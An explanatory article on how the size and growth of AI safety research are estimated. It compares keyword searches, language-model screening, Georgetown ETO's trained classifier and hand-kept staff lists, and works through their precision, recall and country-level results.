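# Counting AI safety researchers and papers: keyword bibliometrics versus curated estimates

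## What is being counted, and the ways of counting it

AI safety research is work on preventing artificial intelligence systems from causing harm, whether through faults, misuse or the pursuit of goals their makers did not intend. Technical AI safety research is the scientific and engineering part, such as developing new training methods, testing for dangerous behaviour and building tools to inspect the inside of a model. The rest is policy, advocacy and governance work. People have estimated the size of the field in two ways. Some search the scientific literature and count the papers that belong to the field. Others list the organisations they know of and add up the staff.

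Estimates of the field's size differ widely. Figures on the *AI safety* page of a public dashboard from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) imply about 56,000 English-language articles for 2019 to 2024. A hand-kept list of organisations gives about 600 full-time technical researchers in 2025. If those 600 people had written all the articles, each would have averaged more than fifteen a year for six years. Estimates of growth also differ. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026), which counts papers at three large machine-learning conferences, shows the number of safety papers more than doubling every year from 2022 to 2025. The list of organisations shows the number of researchers growing by about 21% a year.

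People use both kinds of number to argue about money, careers and regulation. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, cited an estimate that 1–3% of AI publications are on safety, and called on large technology companies and public funders to put at least one-third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use. The news site Semafor used a Georgetown figure of 2% to argue for more public grant money. Writers mostly use headcounts to show that the field is neglected. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, in its guide *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, cites a total of 1,100 technical and non-technical people, and suggests that a few thousand is more accurate. It compares that with the World Health Organization's more than 8,000 employees and concludes that each extra person can make a bigger difference in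 so small a field. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, used headcounts to judge AI companies and reckoned that the people working on safety might all fit on one transatlantic flight.

### Papers, authors, staff and full-time equivalents

Papers are the easiest unit to count because databases already hold their titles and abstracts, but counts differ in what they include as a paper. According to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, the Georgetown count covers articles with English titles and abstracts, so it leaves out work that appeared only in Chinese and research that was never made public. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* counts only main-conference papers and acknowledges that this misses workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, where a large part of safety work appears. Paper counts also don't measure effort, since a short commentary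 and the product of two years of experiments each add one. ETO warns that publications are a single, incomplete indicator of activity.

Counting authors gives a very generous estimate of the number of researchers. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 6,442 conference papers on AI safety and AI ethics. These had 20,690 authors, of whom 4,564, or 22%, had written more than one of them. The other 16,000 or so could include anyone who helped with a single experiment.

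A staff member is someone on the payroll of an organisation or team that works on safety. Staff counts include people who never publish but leave out a university researcher who writes one safety paper between other projects. A full-time equivalent (FTE) is one person's full working time for a year, so two half-time researchers make one FTE. An engineer who spends one day a week on safety could, in the same year, co-author three papers, appear on no safety team's or organisation's staff list, and count as 0.2 FTE.

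Writers sometimes switch between units, which changes what a figure means. 80,000 Hours cites 1,100 people, but the figure was originally a count of full-time equivalents (FTEs), so the number of people may well be higher. Bengio and colleagues cite a share of publications alongside a share of budgets, but 3% of papers need not mean 3% of spending. The figures also cover different periods. The 56,000 articles were published over six years, an average of about 9,300 a year, while the 600 researchers are the workforce at one date.

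### Four instruments

A keyword filter selects a paper if its title or abstract contains a word or phrase from a fixed list. The 114 safety terms that Roytburg and Miller drew up include "power-seeking" and "jailbreaking" (tricking a chatbot into giving answers it was trained to refuse), but also "testing" and "validation". The method takes little effort, and anyone with the list can repeat the search. But it can select irrelevant papers because words have several senses. Silva and Oduro (2026) point out in *Whose Safety?* that "alignment" can mean fitting a system to human values or lining up two images, and "bias" can be statistical or social. A filter will also miss safety papers that use none of the listed terms.

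To train a classifier, people label a sample of papers as safety or not, and developers use those labels to build a statistical model that marks every other paper in the collection. The figure of 56,000 articles comes from a classifier that ETO built, partly through keyword rules, from articles Georgetown staff had labelled under a written definition. A classifier can combine many signals, so it can identify a safety paper that contains none of the obvious words. It is harder to inspect than a list of terms, and its results reflect the labellers' beliefs about the field.

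In a language-model count, the researcher defines several classes, and a large language model reads each paper's title and abstract and assigns the paper to one of them. The method can take context into account and needs no training sample, though a careful user still checks some of the answers by hand. The results depend mostly on the definitions. Silva and Oduro stress that they supply the definition of safety themselves rather than having their models learn it from the data, and they regard that definition as their main design decision. Some researchers use two methods in sequence. Roytburg and Miller applied the keyword filter first and gave a language model only the papers that passed.

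A hand-kept list starts from organisations rather than papers. Its author writes down the organisations that work on safety and estimates how many people each one employs on it, using team pages, staff LinkedIn profiles and published work. Both the estimates and the choice of organisations are judgements. The list can include people who publish nothing, but it misses any group that its author has never heard of or does not consider a safety group. 80,000 Hours suspects that the total of 1,100 is too low because it covers only organisations that explicitly present themselves as working on "AI safety". Other lists cover research agendas and do not aim to count staff. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) is one such list, compiled in only about an hour per entry for new researchers, policy people and funders who want to see what is under way.

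### Recall, precision and the base rate

Any rule for sorting papers can miss papers that belong to the field and select papers that do not. Recall is the share of the field's papers that the rule selects. The false-positive rate is the share of papers outside the field that it selects. Precision is the share of the selected papers that belong to the field. The base rate is the field's true share of all papers in the collection.

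Suppose a collection holds 10,000 papers, of which 200 are safety papers, a base rate of 2%. A keyword filter with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% would find 180 of the safety papers, but it would also select 490 of the other 9,800.

| | Safety papers | Other papers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Left out | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

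Of the 670 selected papers 180 are right, a precision of 27%. Someone who gave 670 as the size of the field would overstate it more than threefold, using a filter that sorts about 95% of all papers correctly. In general, with base rate b, recall r and false-positive rate f,

precision = (r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 − b)).

Precision is low in the example because the base rate is low. If half of the 10,000 papers were safety papers, the same filter would select 4,500 safety papers and 250 others, and its precision would be 95%. A precision figure from a test sample rich in safety papers is therefore a poor guide to how the filter will do on the literature at large, where safety papers are rare. People know how rare they are only from counts of this kind. ETO estimates that safety makes up about 2% of all AI research, and *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* gives a figure of 4.2% of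 papers at the three conferences. At a base rate of 2% and a recall of 90%, the false-positive rate must fall to about 1.8% for half of the selected papers to be safety papers.

Recall and precision also apply loosely to a hand-kept list. Overlooking an organisation lowers recall, and including one that does little safety work lowers precision. But both errors are much harder to measure, because there is no larger collection from which to draw a test sample.

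### Topics on the border

Informed people would disagree about whether many papers count as AI safety, but all of this arithmetic assumes that somebody can say which 200 papers do. AI safety has no authoritative journal and no single category in the main research repositories, and ETO found "no widely accepted standards for what's in and out". Four topics show how far practice differs.

An image classifier is robust if, for example, it still recognises a road sign in fog or after someone has put a sticker on it. Fairness research concerns whether a system that scores loan applicants, for instance, treats different groups alike. Explainability covers methods for showing why a model gave its output. The fourth topic is chatbot jailbreaks.

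| Topic | ETO | Roytburg and Miller | *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | Silva and Oduro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness of image classifiers | Safety | Safety | Resistance to deliberate attacks is safety; other reliability work is not | Reliability, a separate class |
| Fairness and social bias | Safety, apart from theoretical or normative work | Ethics | Ethics | Ethics, unless the paper treats bias mainly as a safety problem of advanced models |
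| Explainability | Safety | Safety | A separate class, though interpretability is safety | Divided between classes |
| Jailbreaks of chatbots | Safety, as adversarial inputs | Safety | Safety | Safety |

Jailbreaks are the only topic that all the counts classify the same way. The counts differ on the other topics because each group wanted to know something different. ETO defines safety research as work on getting AI systems to do their intended job in real conditions with minimal adverse side effects. That includes work on a sign-reader that fails in fog or a credit score that discriminates. ETO made the definition broad on purpose, to cover many plausible views of the field. Silva and Oduro wanted the narrower sense that prevails in leading AI companies' safety policies, which is work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe.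 Neither choice is a mistake, but ETO's definition gives a much larger number than a reader chiefly worried about loss of control would have in mind.

Explainability is the hardest topic to classify, because two papers with similar techniques can fall on different sides of the line between safety and ethics. Silva and Oduro count a study as safety if it gives general insight into how models represent things or reason, even if it uses a toy model. They count explanations for the people affected by a decision as ethics. Privacy divides similarly, with methods for learning from data without exposing it counted as ethics and attacks that extract private data from a language model counted as safety. ETO tends to leave out policy papers even when they discuss AI safety, whereas *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* has a safety subdomain for policy and governance.

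A topic can also stop being counted as safety research. Training language models on human ratings of their answers began as a safety topic, but according to *A genealogy of AI safety* it stopped being one when it became standard practice, with preprints on it rising from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. Yet *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* still lists "alignment training", the natural heading for such work, as its second-largest safety subdomain, with 457 papers.

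Silva and Oduro measured the disagreement using the many papers their collection shared with Roytburg and Miller's. Of the 1,882 shared papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety, Silva and Oduro classed 27% as safety, 31% as reliability, 32% as general machine learning and 10% as ethics. Some of the papers in the general class use safety vocabulary in another sense, as in "conservative" reinforcement learning, so misclassification may explain part of the gap. The two studies agreed on 81% of ethics papers.

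## Keyword lists checked against hand-labelled papers

A keyword list alone doesn't show how many unrelated papers contain its words. People who count papers this way therefore test the list on a sample they have labelled by hand, or have a human reader or a language model check every paper the list selects. Three studies that searched for AI safety papers give enough figures to show how much such a check removes. It removed 46% of the papers in one study, between two-thirds and three-quarters in another, and 86% in the third.

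### Taking keywords from surveys

To measure how often safety and ethics researchers work together, Roytburg and Miller searched for both groups' papers in the proceedings of twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025. They took keywords from the section headings and introductions of several surveys of each field. Two graduate researchers, one with expertise in safety and the other in ethics, reviewed the lists. Roytburg and Miller report 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, but their printed lists contain only 81 and 82. A paper passed the filter if it matched at least one keyword from either list.

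Some of the safety keywords are rare outside the field, such as "corrigibility" (accepting correction or shutdown) and "specification gaming" (meeting the letter of a goal while defeating its purpose). Others are common throughout research. Most machine-learning papers describe some kind of "testing", and many mention "validation", the routine check of a model on data outside its training set. "Black-box models" fits any model whose inner workings the researcher cannot see, whether or not the paper treats that as a danger. "Phase transitions" comes from physics, and "model organism" from biology, where it means a species that many laboratories study, such as the fruit fly. The ethics list also mixes specific terms such as "digital colonialism" with broader ones such as "copyright" and "facial recognition", so a paper that only makes face recognition more accurate would match.

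To test the lists, Roytburg and Miller put together 225 hand-labelled papers: 75 on safety, 75 on ethics and 75 on neither. The safety keywords matched 68 of the 75 safety papers (90.67%), and the ethics keywords matched 80% of the ethics papers. Both figures probably overstate how well the lists work, because the safety and ethics papers came from the same surveys as the keywords. Researchers outside the literature those surveys cover might describe the same problem in other words, and this test could not measure how often that happens.

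The false-positive rates were 41.3% for the safety keywords and 56% for the ethics keywords. The 41.3% appears to be 62 of the 150 test papers that were not about safety, rather than the share of ordinary machine-learning papers that the safety list wrongly selects. Half of those 150 were ethics papers, which share much of their vocabulary with safety papers. A study of biased hiring software, for example, may discuss explainability or testing. The percentage would also fit 31 of the 75 unrelated papers, but that reading seems unlikely because those papers came from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and the two lists together selected only 13% of all NeurIPS papers in the main run.

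Even on the more likely reading, the test is hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. A rate of 56% would mean that 84 of the 150 papers outside ethics matched an ethics keyword. If 13% of the unrelated papers matched, they account for about ten of the 84, and the other 74 must have been safety papers. Nearly every safety paper in the test would then have contained an ethics keyword, but only 9.5% of the papers in the finished dataset matched both lists. Either the test papers were unusual or the matching worked differently in the main run, so the test's false-positive rates are a poor guide to the rates for the conference papers.

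### What the language model rejected

Roytburg and Miller added the language model as a second filter because of the high false-positive rates. They sent Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash titles and abstracts in batches of eight, with each batch drawn from one conference. They told it to ignore mere keywords and accept a paper only if its main contribution was to AI safety or AI ethics. For each paper, the model returned a yes or no, a confidence score and a one-sentence reason.

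| Conference or archive | All papers | After keywords | After language model | Share the model kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACL Anthology (language processing) | 52,604 | 6,174 | 2,156 | 35% |
| NeurIPS (machine learning) | 15,407 | 1,970 | 1,038 | 53% |
| AAAI (general AI) | 14,137 | 1,022 | 779 | 76% |
| ICLR (machine learning) | 10,599 | 613 | 602 | 98% |
| ICML (machine learning) | 7,979 | 449 | 406 | 90% |
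| FAccT (fairness and accountability) | 890 | 843 | 814 | 97% |
| AIES (ethics and society) | 583 | 560 | 535 | 96% |
| SaTML (secure and trustworthy machine learning) | 130 | 115 | 112 | 97% |
| Total as published | 102,329 | 11,831 | 6,442 | 54% |

The rows of the keyword column add up to 11,746, which is 85 fewer than the published total. Exactly 85 papers at the three specialised conferences (FAccT, AIES and SaTML) matched no keyword, so the total probably includes every paper from those conferences.

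The model rejected few papers from the specialised conferences, where nearly everything is on topic, but it rejected almost two-thirds of those the keywords had selected from the ACL Anthology. Some of these presumably used words like "validation" in the ordinary way, but the model's instructions also narrowed the definition of a relevant paper. Roytburg and Miller told it to reject papers that merely apply AI to another domain, and papers about a dataset or survey without a new contribution to ethics or safety. A paper presenting a collection of hateful posts for training a content filter could fail under those rules, even though it uses "hate speech" in the intended sense.

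The gap between NeurIPS and ICLR is harder to explain. The conferences are similar and attract many of the same researchers, yet the keywords matched 12.8% of the papers at NeurIPS and 5.8% at ICLR. The model then rejected 932 papers from NeurIPS and 11 from ICLR. A list that includes "testing" and "validation" should pick up plenty of irrelevant papers at either conference. Roytburg and Miller offer no explanation, but a difference in how they ran the filter seems more likely than a difference in the papers. After the model's check, the shares are much closer, at 6.7% for NeurIPS and 5.7% for ICLR. Using keywords alone would have suggested that safety and ethics papers make up more than twice as large a share of NeurIPS as of ICLR.

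If the model's verdicts in the table were right, the keywords wrongly selected 932 of the roughly 14,400 NeurIPS papers outside both fields. That false-positive rate of 6.5% is far lower than the 41.3% in the 225-paper test, but so few NeurIPS papers belong to either field that nearly half of the papers selected were still false positives.

Two annotators checked 120 of the model's decisions, 40 each from ACL 2025, NeurIPS 2024 and ICML 2022. They agreed with each other on 111 papers. One agreed with the model on 109 and the other on 113. Roytburg and Miller report a Cohen's kappa of .925 between the annotators. Kappa discounts the agreement expected by chance, but 111 divided by 120 is exactly .925, so the figure appears to be the raw agreement rate. If each annotator accepted about half of the papers, kappa would be around .85, which is still high. The sample contained no ICLR papers, so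 it doesn't help explain why the model rejected so few there.

The keywords also determined each accepted paper's field. Although the model had returned a category, Roytburg and Miller sorted papers by the share of their matched keywords that came from the safety list. A paper that matched only safety keywords counted as pure safety. This gave 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. Under this rule, an ethics paper whose only matching keyword is "testing" correctly passes the model's check but then counts as safety. That may be one reason Silva and Oduro placed 10% of the safety papers they shared with this dataset in ethics. The published version of Roytburg and Miller shows 510 papers across both fields in 2020 and 1,871 in 2024, growth of about 38% a year.

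### A list of everyday words

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) used a much looser keyword list. The study collected 9,439 generative-AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025 to compare what five AI companies and six American universities publish on the safety and reliability of generative AI. Most of the papers came from a search of OpenAlex, an open database of research, for terms such as "language model", "GPT" and "transformer". A transformer is a type of neural network but also a piece of electrical equipment, so the collection may include a few irrelevant papers.

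Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for 23 terms to find the safety papers. The list included "safety", "alignment" and "oversight", but also "evaluation", "benchmarking", "testing", "control", "risk" and "trust". About half of the 9,439 papers contained at least one of the terms. An OpenAI language model then classified each of these papers as safety and reliability research or not, which removed around two-thirds and left 1,178.

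These fractions are rounded and don't quite fit together. Half of 9,439 is about 4,700, and removing two-thirds of that would leave nearly 1,600 papers, but the final share of 12.5% is about 1,180. Either the keywords selected well under half or the model removed closer to three-quarters. By the keywords alone, about half of the generative-AI research at these institutions would count as safety work, compared with 12.5% after the model's check.

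Strauss and colleagues don't describe the papers that the model removed, but the keyword list suggests what many of them were. Almost every paper that introduces a language model has a section on evaluation, where its developers use benchmarks to show that it beats earlier models. "Control" appears in robotics papers and in any experiment with a control group. In machine translation, "alignment" means matching the words of a sentence to those of its translation.

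Some work on performance alone may also have passed the second stage. The definition given to the model covered anything that identifies or reduces harm or makes models safer and more reliable, before or after release. One of its eight categories, testing and evaluation, explicitly included performance benchmarking. Strauss and colleagues report no test on hand-labelled papers, so the precision and recall of both stages are unknown. Repeating the second stage would also be difficult because they name the model as o3-mini in the main text and o4-mini in the appendix.

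### Human screening and a wide definition

For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) screened papers by reading them. On 1 November 2023 they searched Web of Science and Scopus, two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research from all disciplines. A paper's title, abstract or author keywords had to contain an AI term and a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They also had to contain a word connected with some stage in the life of an AI system, but "model", "data" and "system" all counted, and few AI abstracts lack all three. The search produced 2,666 papers, not counting duplicates. Another 117 came from snowball sampling, which meant starting from 11 influential papers and following citations to others, in the hope of finding important work that had not been peer reviewed.

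The reviewers screened the titles and abstracts, then the full texts. They rejected a paper if it was not mainly about AI, if its stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe AI, or if its results applied only to one narrow use. They kept 383 of the 2,783 papers, or 14%. The motivation rule lets a human reader exclude papers that match the search terms but were written for another purpose. For example, "robust" is a standard word in statistics for a method that still works when some of the data are wrong. Under this rule, a paper on such a method counts as AI safety only if making AI safe is part of its stated motivation.

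The collection is still very broad after this screening. The largest group of papers deals with noise and outliers, for example how classifiers can learn from wrongly labelled data. The smallest deals with undesirable behaviour, such as agents that modify themselves or resist correction, and only a few papers in it discuss existential risk directly.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh consider this breadth a reason to define the field widely. They argue that tying AI safety to existential risk may exclude researchers who work on safety for other reasons, lead the public to think that safety concerns only extreme scenarios, and turn people who doubt those scenarios against safety measures in general. They would rather treat AI safety as a continuation of the safety engineering developed for aircraft, medicines and computer networks, but they still regard existential risk as a legitimate part of the field.

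Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, answers two objections to this view. The first is that repairs to present-day systems will not scale to a superintelligent one. She replies that safety engineering has always advanced in small steps, and that early aircraft inspections grew into today's strict airworthiness rules over decades of learning from failures. The second is that talk of extinction usefully concentrates attention and money. She agrees that focus has value, but thinks it does harm once it crowds out other research or erodes public trust.

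The case for a wide definition may well be right, but the count of 383 papers supports it less than it seems to. The small number of papers on extinction reflects the search as well as the field. Searching for words beginning with "robust" favours work on robustness, and a search for "existential risk" or "loss of control" would have produced a different mixture. The databases also leave out most preprints and all web forums, as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge, and much of the writing on catastrophic risk has appeared there.

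### Words with several meanings

Keyword searches work better when a field has its own vocabulary. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025) compared keywords with a language model that read the full texts, using each to find scientific papers related to any kind of AI. It reports that the keywords had high precision, although the language model was better at detecting AI-related work. In a modern abstract, a phrase like "neural network" rarely refers to anything outside AI. AI safety relies on "safe", "robust", "control" and "risk", which were in use throughout engineering long before AI safety became a field. Even specialists share terms across different lines of work. According to *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a review of how people validate AI agents, "assurance", "evaluation" and "monitoring" each span overlapping research programmes.

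More specific terms help. Strauss and colleagues ran separate keyword searches for particular risks and compared the results with the language model's classifications. Of the papers that matched disclosure terms, such as "model cards" (standard fact sheets about a model) and "auditing", the language model had classed 85% as safety and reliability research. For behaviour terms, which included "persuasive" and "addictive" as well as "sycophancy", the figure was only 38%. Each group was small, with about 22 papers after an adjustment for shared authorship.

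Roytburg and Miller similarly narrowed some of their keywords by adding a word or two. Their printed list has "AI robustness" instead of "robustness", and "AI alignment research" instead of "alignment", which excludes papers on aligning images. But a paper on "adversarial examples" (inputs altered to fool a model) that uses the phrase "robust accuracy" contains neither keyword, and it isn't counted unless it matches another one on the list.

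### Relevant papers that use none of the words

At the three specialised conferences, Roytburg and Miller's two lists together missed 85 of 1,603 papers, or about 5%. At SaTML, the conference closest to technical safety, they missed 15 of 130, or 12%. Some of the missed papers may have been off topic. But papers written for a specialised conference are likely to use its vocabulary, so the lists probably miss a larger share of the safety papers at general conferences.

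Following references can uncover papers that a search missed. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) reviews work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. A search of four digital libraries returned 1,235 papers, of which 41 met the review's criteria. The reviewers then checked the reference lists of those 41 and found 46 more that met the same criteria.

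The increase was larger still when Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) extended their earlier collection in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. They gathered papers by hand, mainly from the websites of individual researchers and of 35 laboratories and other organisations, and applied the same criteria as before. This added 1,397 papers to the original 383. Not all of these are papers the keywords missed, because the new collection runs to July 2025, some twenty months later than the old one, and includes preprints that the two databases do not cover. Keywords cannot find a paper that is missing from the database. OpenAlex, for example, held no papers from Anthropic, so Strauss and colleagues had to copy the company's list of publications from its website.

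The field's vocabulary also changes faster than the keyword lists. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found terms such as "machine unlearning" (making a trained model lose particular knowledge) and "chain-of-thought monitoring" (watching a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble) almost exclusively in safety papers. Neither term is among the keywords that Roytburg and Miller print. *Beyond Component Testing* also followed citations in its searches, which ended in March 2026, but it lists terms that emerged later as a remaining risk.

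Checking the selected papers cannot recover relevant papers that the keywords missed. A language model or a human reader can remove an irrelevant paper, such as one on fruit flies, but sees only papers that matched a keyword. Roytburg and Miller's annotators checked 120 decisions, all about papers that the keywords had already selected.

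## Georgetown's trained classifier and its count of AI safety articles

A trained classifier can find some of the papers that a keyword search misses, because its developers can run it on every AI paper in a database. ETO, part of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), produces the largest count of this kind and publishes the results on its Research Almanac dashboard. The articles come from CSET's Merged Academic Corpus. According to ETO's *Documentation*, the corpus combines five databases and holds more than 280 million scholarly articles, including journal papers, conference papers and preprints.

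Aiken, Dunham and colleagues (2024) explain in *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* that CSET prefers trained models to keyword lists because the lists take a lot of time to write, test and update. The safety classifier still partly has this problem, since ETO built it mostly from keyword rules.

### The definition

ETO defines safety research as work that helps AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world use, and its written guidance explains how to apply each part of that definition. Safety must be the main subject, so a short impact assessment in an otherwise unrelated paper isn't enough. The link to safety must also be direct. ETO would probably leave out a paper arguing that utilitarian ethics is better than an ethics of duty, but would probably include one that describes how to make an AI system follow utilitarian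 values. A better general-purpose training algorithm doesn't count, even though greater accuracy may make a system more robust.

Developers often don't state what they intend a system to do. In that case, the labeller assumes they don't want anything a reasonable outsider would condemn. A self-driving car that kills someone has therefore failed at its intended function. Side effects count only if they follow directly from the system's actions, which rules out a paper on how widespread AI might eventually destabilise some kinds of government.

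The guidance includes robustness, explainability, bias, alignment with human values, the monitoring and control of AI systems, and reward specification, which means giving a system a goal that captures what its designers want. It also includes less obvious topics, such as training for users and AI systems that work well alongside people.

ETO leaves out research agendas, studies of the safety field itself (such as its own count) and work that applies AI to safety problems in other fields, such as crime prevention. Papers on public policy are unlikely to count because they mostly concern incentives for developers, not how to build or use a safe system. Papers that mainly reframe a problem or stress better benchmark scores are also unlikely to count. If the subject is unclear, the labeller leaves the paper out.

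These rules make the definition broad for engineering and fairly narrow for conceptual and policy work. They include a method for training an image classifier on noisy data but probably exclude *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, in which Bengio and colleagues call for more safety research and stronger governance.

ETO wanted a definition that would cover many plausible views of the field and that users would find intuitive, experts would accept and different labellers could apply consistently. It believes the result roughly matches how other informed people would define the field, but it warns readers with a narrower interest, such as one type of bias, that its figures may describe a different body of work.

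When ETO searched for prominent, fast-growing clusters of safety research in 2024, it highlighted data poisoning (tampering with a model's training data), algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning, gender bias and the detection of unfamiliar inputs. None of these is mainly about losing control of an AI system. Semafor noted that some people in the field welcome the spread of the term "AI safety" to subjects such as bias, while others object. A broad definition does suit one common use of the figures, which is arguing that safety is a small part of AI research, because the share must be even smaller under most narrower definitions.

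### Training the classifier

ETO sorts articles in two steps. One model identifies articles about AI, and the safety classifier is then applied only to those articles, so a paper on AI risk that the first model misses cannot be counted as safety research. CSET trained the first model on papers from the preprint server arXiv, where authors choose subject tags and editors revise them.

To build the safety classifier, ETO collected general AI articles and recent papers from conferences, workshops and online collections relevant to safety. Staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and labelled each as safety or not. Other CSET researchers independently labelled 256 of them and agreed with the first label 75% of the time.

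ETO then used weak supervision, in which developers write many rough labelling rules, combine the results into approximate labels and train a model on those labels. It added 15,000 unlabelled AI articles to the 2,806 and used 15% of the collection to develop the rules, 15% for validation and 70% for training. The training labels came from the rules, even for articles that staff had already labelled by hand. ETO used the hand labels mainly to write the rules and test the result.

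Of the 83 rules, 69 looked for keywords, text patterns or date ranges in an article's title, abstract, place of publication or year. The other 14 used groups of articles with similar wording. ETO kept a rule only if at least 74% of the development articles that the rule selected had the right label. Of the development articles, 99% matched at least one rule, and the average article matched about five. ETO then used the approximate labels to fit a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that combines evidence into a probability.

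The date rules could affect measured growth. ETO used publication year because it thought this would help separate safety research from other work. If a rule treats a recent date as evidence of safety research, the classifier may select a new paper and reject an older one with nearly the same content. The count would then rise faster than the research. ETO does not say how many rules used dates or how much they affected the final model.

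The classifier's age is another concern. ETO introduced it in 2023, and the corpus's log of major changes lists no replacement, so its rules predate much of the vocabulary researchers now use for language model safety. The classifier may still recognise newer papers by their other words, but the published tests don't show how well.

### How accurate the classifier is

On the validation articles, the classifier had a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8%. About one in four of the articles it selected were not on safety, and it missed about one in five of those that were. The F1 score combines the two figures into one that is high only if both are high:

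F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

This gives an F1 of 76.3% for the safety articles. ETO also reports a macro-averaged F1 of 82.5%, which is the plain average of the F1 for safety articles and the F1 for all other articles, so the F1 for the other articles must be about 88.7%. The average is higher mostly because articles unrelated to safety are easier to recognise.

Together, these scores imply that about 31% of the validation articles were on safety. In a sample of 1,000 articles with the same mix, the classifier would find about 246 of the 309 safety articles and wrongly select about 91 of the other 691. Safety articles are about ten times rarer in AI research as a whole, so the precision there could be well below 73.1%, which matters when using these error rates to correct the count.

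The test was also small. If ETO spread the hand-labelled articles evenly across the three parts, about 420 were available for validation, and only about 130 of those were on safety. With so few safety articles, chance alone could throw the recall off by seven percentage points in either direction.

The labels are uncertain too. If both groups of labellers marked about 31% of the articles as safety, they would have agreed 57% of the time by chance, and their 75% agreement corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.42. By the same arithmetic as before, the classifier matched the validation labels about 85% of the time. The samples may have differed in difficulty, but the classifier seems to have reproduced ETO's labels more closely than CSET's own researchers did. Its precision therefore measures agreement with ETO's reading of the definition, and other specialists might label many of the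 same articles differently.

Some of CSET's other classifiers did better. Aiken and colleagues report 88% precision and 100% recall for research on developing large language models, using a language model to summarise each paper and then classify the summary. A trained model for cybersecurity had 80% precision and 75% recall, which is about the same F1 as for AI safety. It is probably easier to tell whether a paper is about developing a language model than whether it is about safety.

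Outsiders can check some of the safety classifier's labels. Licensing restrictions prevent CSET from releasing the full corpus, but ETO's *Documentation* for a companion dataset describes an open file with the classifier's label for each AI paper in OpenAlex, one of the five databases. ETO updates the file monthly. A researcher could read a random sample of these papers to estimate the classifier's precision on the actual literature.

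### Results from three releases

ETO has published three sets of results, each covering six years. Its April 2024 analysis, *The state of global AI safety research*, covered 2017 to 2022. A 2025 update extended the data to 2023, and the current Almanac page covers 2019 to 2024.

| | 2017–2022 | 2018–2023 | 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety articles | about 30,000 | about 45,000 | about 56,000* |
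| US share | 40% | 30% | 21% |
| US articles | about 12,000* | about 13,500* | 11,829 |
| Chinese share | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Chinese articles | about 3,600* | about 5,400* | 6,772 |
| US share of most-cited articles | 58% | 44% | 30% |
| Chinese share of most-cited articles | 20% | 18% | 16% |

*\* Calculated from ETO's totals and percentages. The most-cited articles are the top 10% in each year of publication.*

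An article counts once for each country where at least one author has an affiliation. A paper by two researchers in Texas and one in Tokyo adds one to the American count and one to the Japanese count, so the countries' shares can add up to more than 100%.

The number of safety articles rose by 315% between 2017 and 2022, and by 312% between 2018 and 2023. In both periods, annual output roughly quadrupled, growing by about 33% a year. AI research as a whole grew by 121% from 2017 to 2022, according to ETO's *The state of global AI research*.

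Both earlier releases put safety at about 2% of AI research, but the share now looks closer to 3%. ETO counted about 1.2 million AI articles for 2017 to 2022, so 30,000 safety articles were already nearly 2.5% of the total. ETO's current page for all AI research lists 261,681 American articles as 14% of the total and 459,932 Chinese articles as 25%. These shares work out to about 1.85 million AI articles overall, and 56,000 safety articles are 3% of that.

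ETO gives the following results for the five countries with the most AI safety articles from 2019 to 2024. The last column compares each country's safety articles with its total AI output.

| Country | Safety articles | Growth in safety articles | Growth in all AI articles | Safety as a share of AI articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 35% | 4.5% |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 119% | 1.5% |
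| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 43% | 3.9% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 48% | 3.2% |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 212% | 1.2% |

India's growth rate is high because it started with few articles. If each country's output rose at a steady rate, India went from about 65 safety articles in 2019 to about 1,000 in 2024, China from about 460 to 2,100, and the United States from about 1,500 to 2,500. The United States grew by only 66% but added about as many articles a year as India did.

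### Why the American share fell

The American share of safety articles fell from 40% in the April 2024 release to 21% on the current page, while the American share of all AI articles fell only from 18% to 14%. The American lead over Europe shrank from 21 points to 12 among all safety articles, and from 43 points to 27 among the most-cited ones. These changes are larger than ETO described in its 2025 update. It wrote that American authors had dropped "a couple percentage points" relative to Europeans and that the difference might not be meaningful.

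Faster growth abroad explains part of the 19-point fall in the United States' share, but growth in China, Europe and India cannot explain most of it. The United States had 3.3 safety articles for every Chinese one in the data for 2017 to 2022, and 1.7 in the data for 2019 to 2024. But China's share stayed at 12% throughout, Europe's slipped from 19% to 18% in the 2025 update, and India's is only 4% on the current page.

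Missing affiliations probably account for much of the rest. According to ETO's *Documentation* for the Almanac, an article with no known affiliation still counts towards the world total but may not count for any country. If a third of all articles lacked a country, a country with 30% of the remaining articles would appear to have only 20% of the total.

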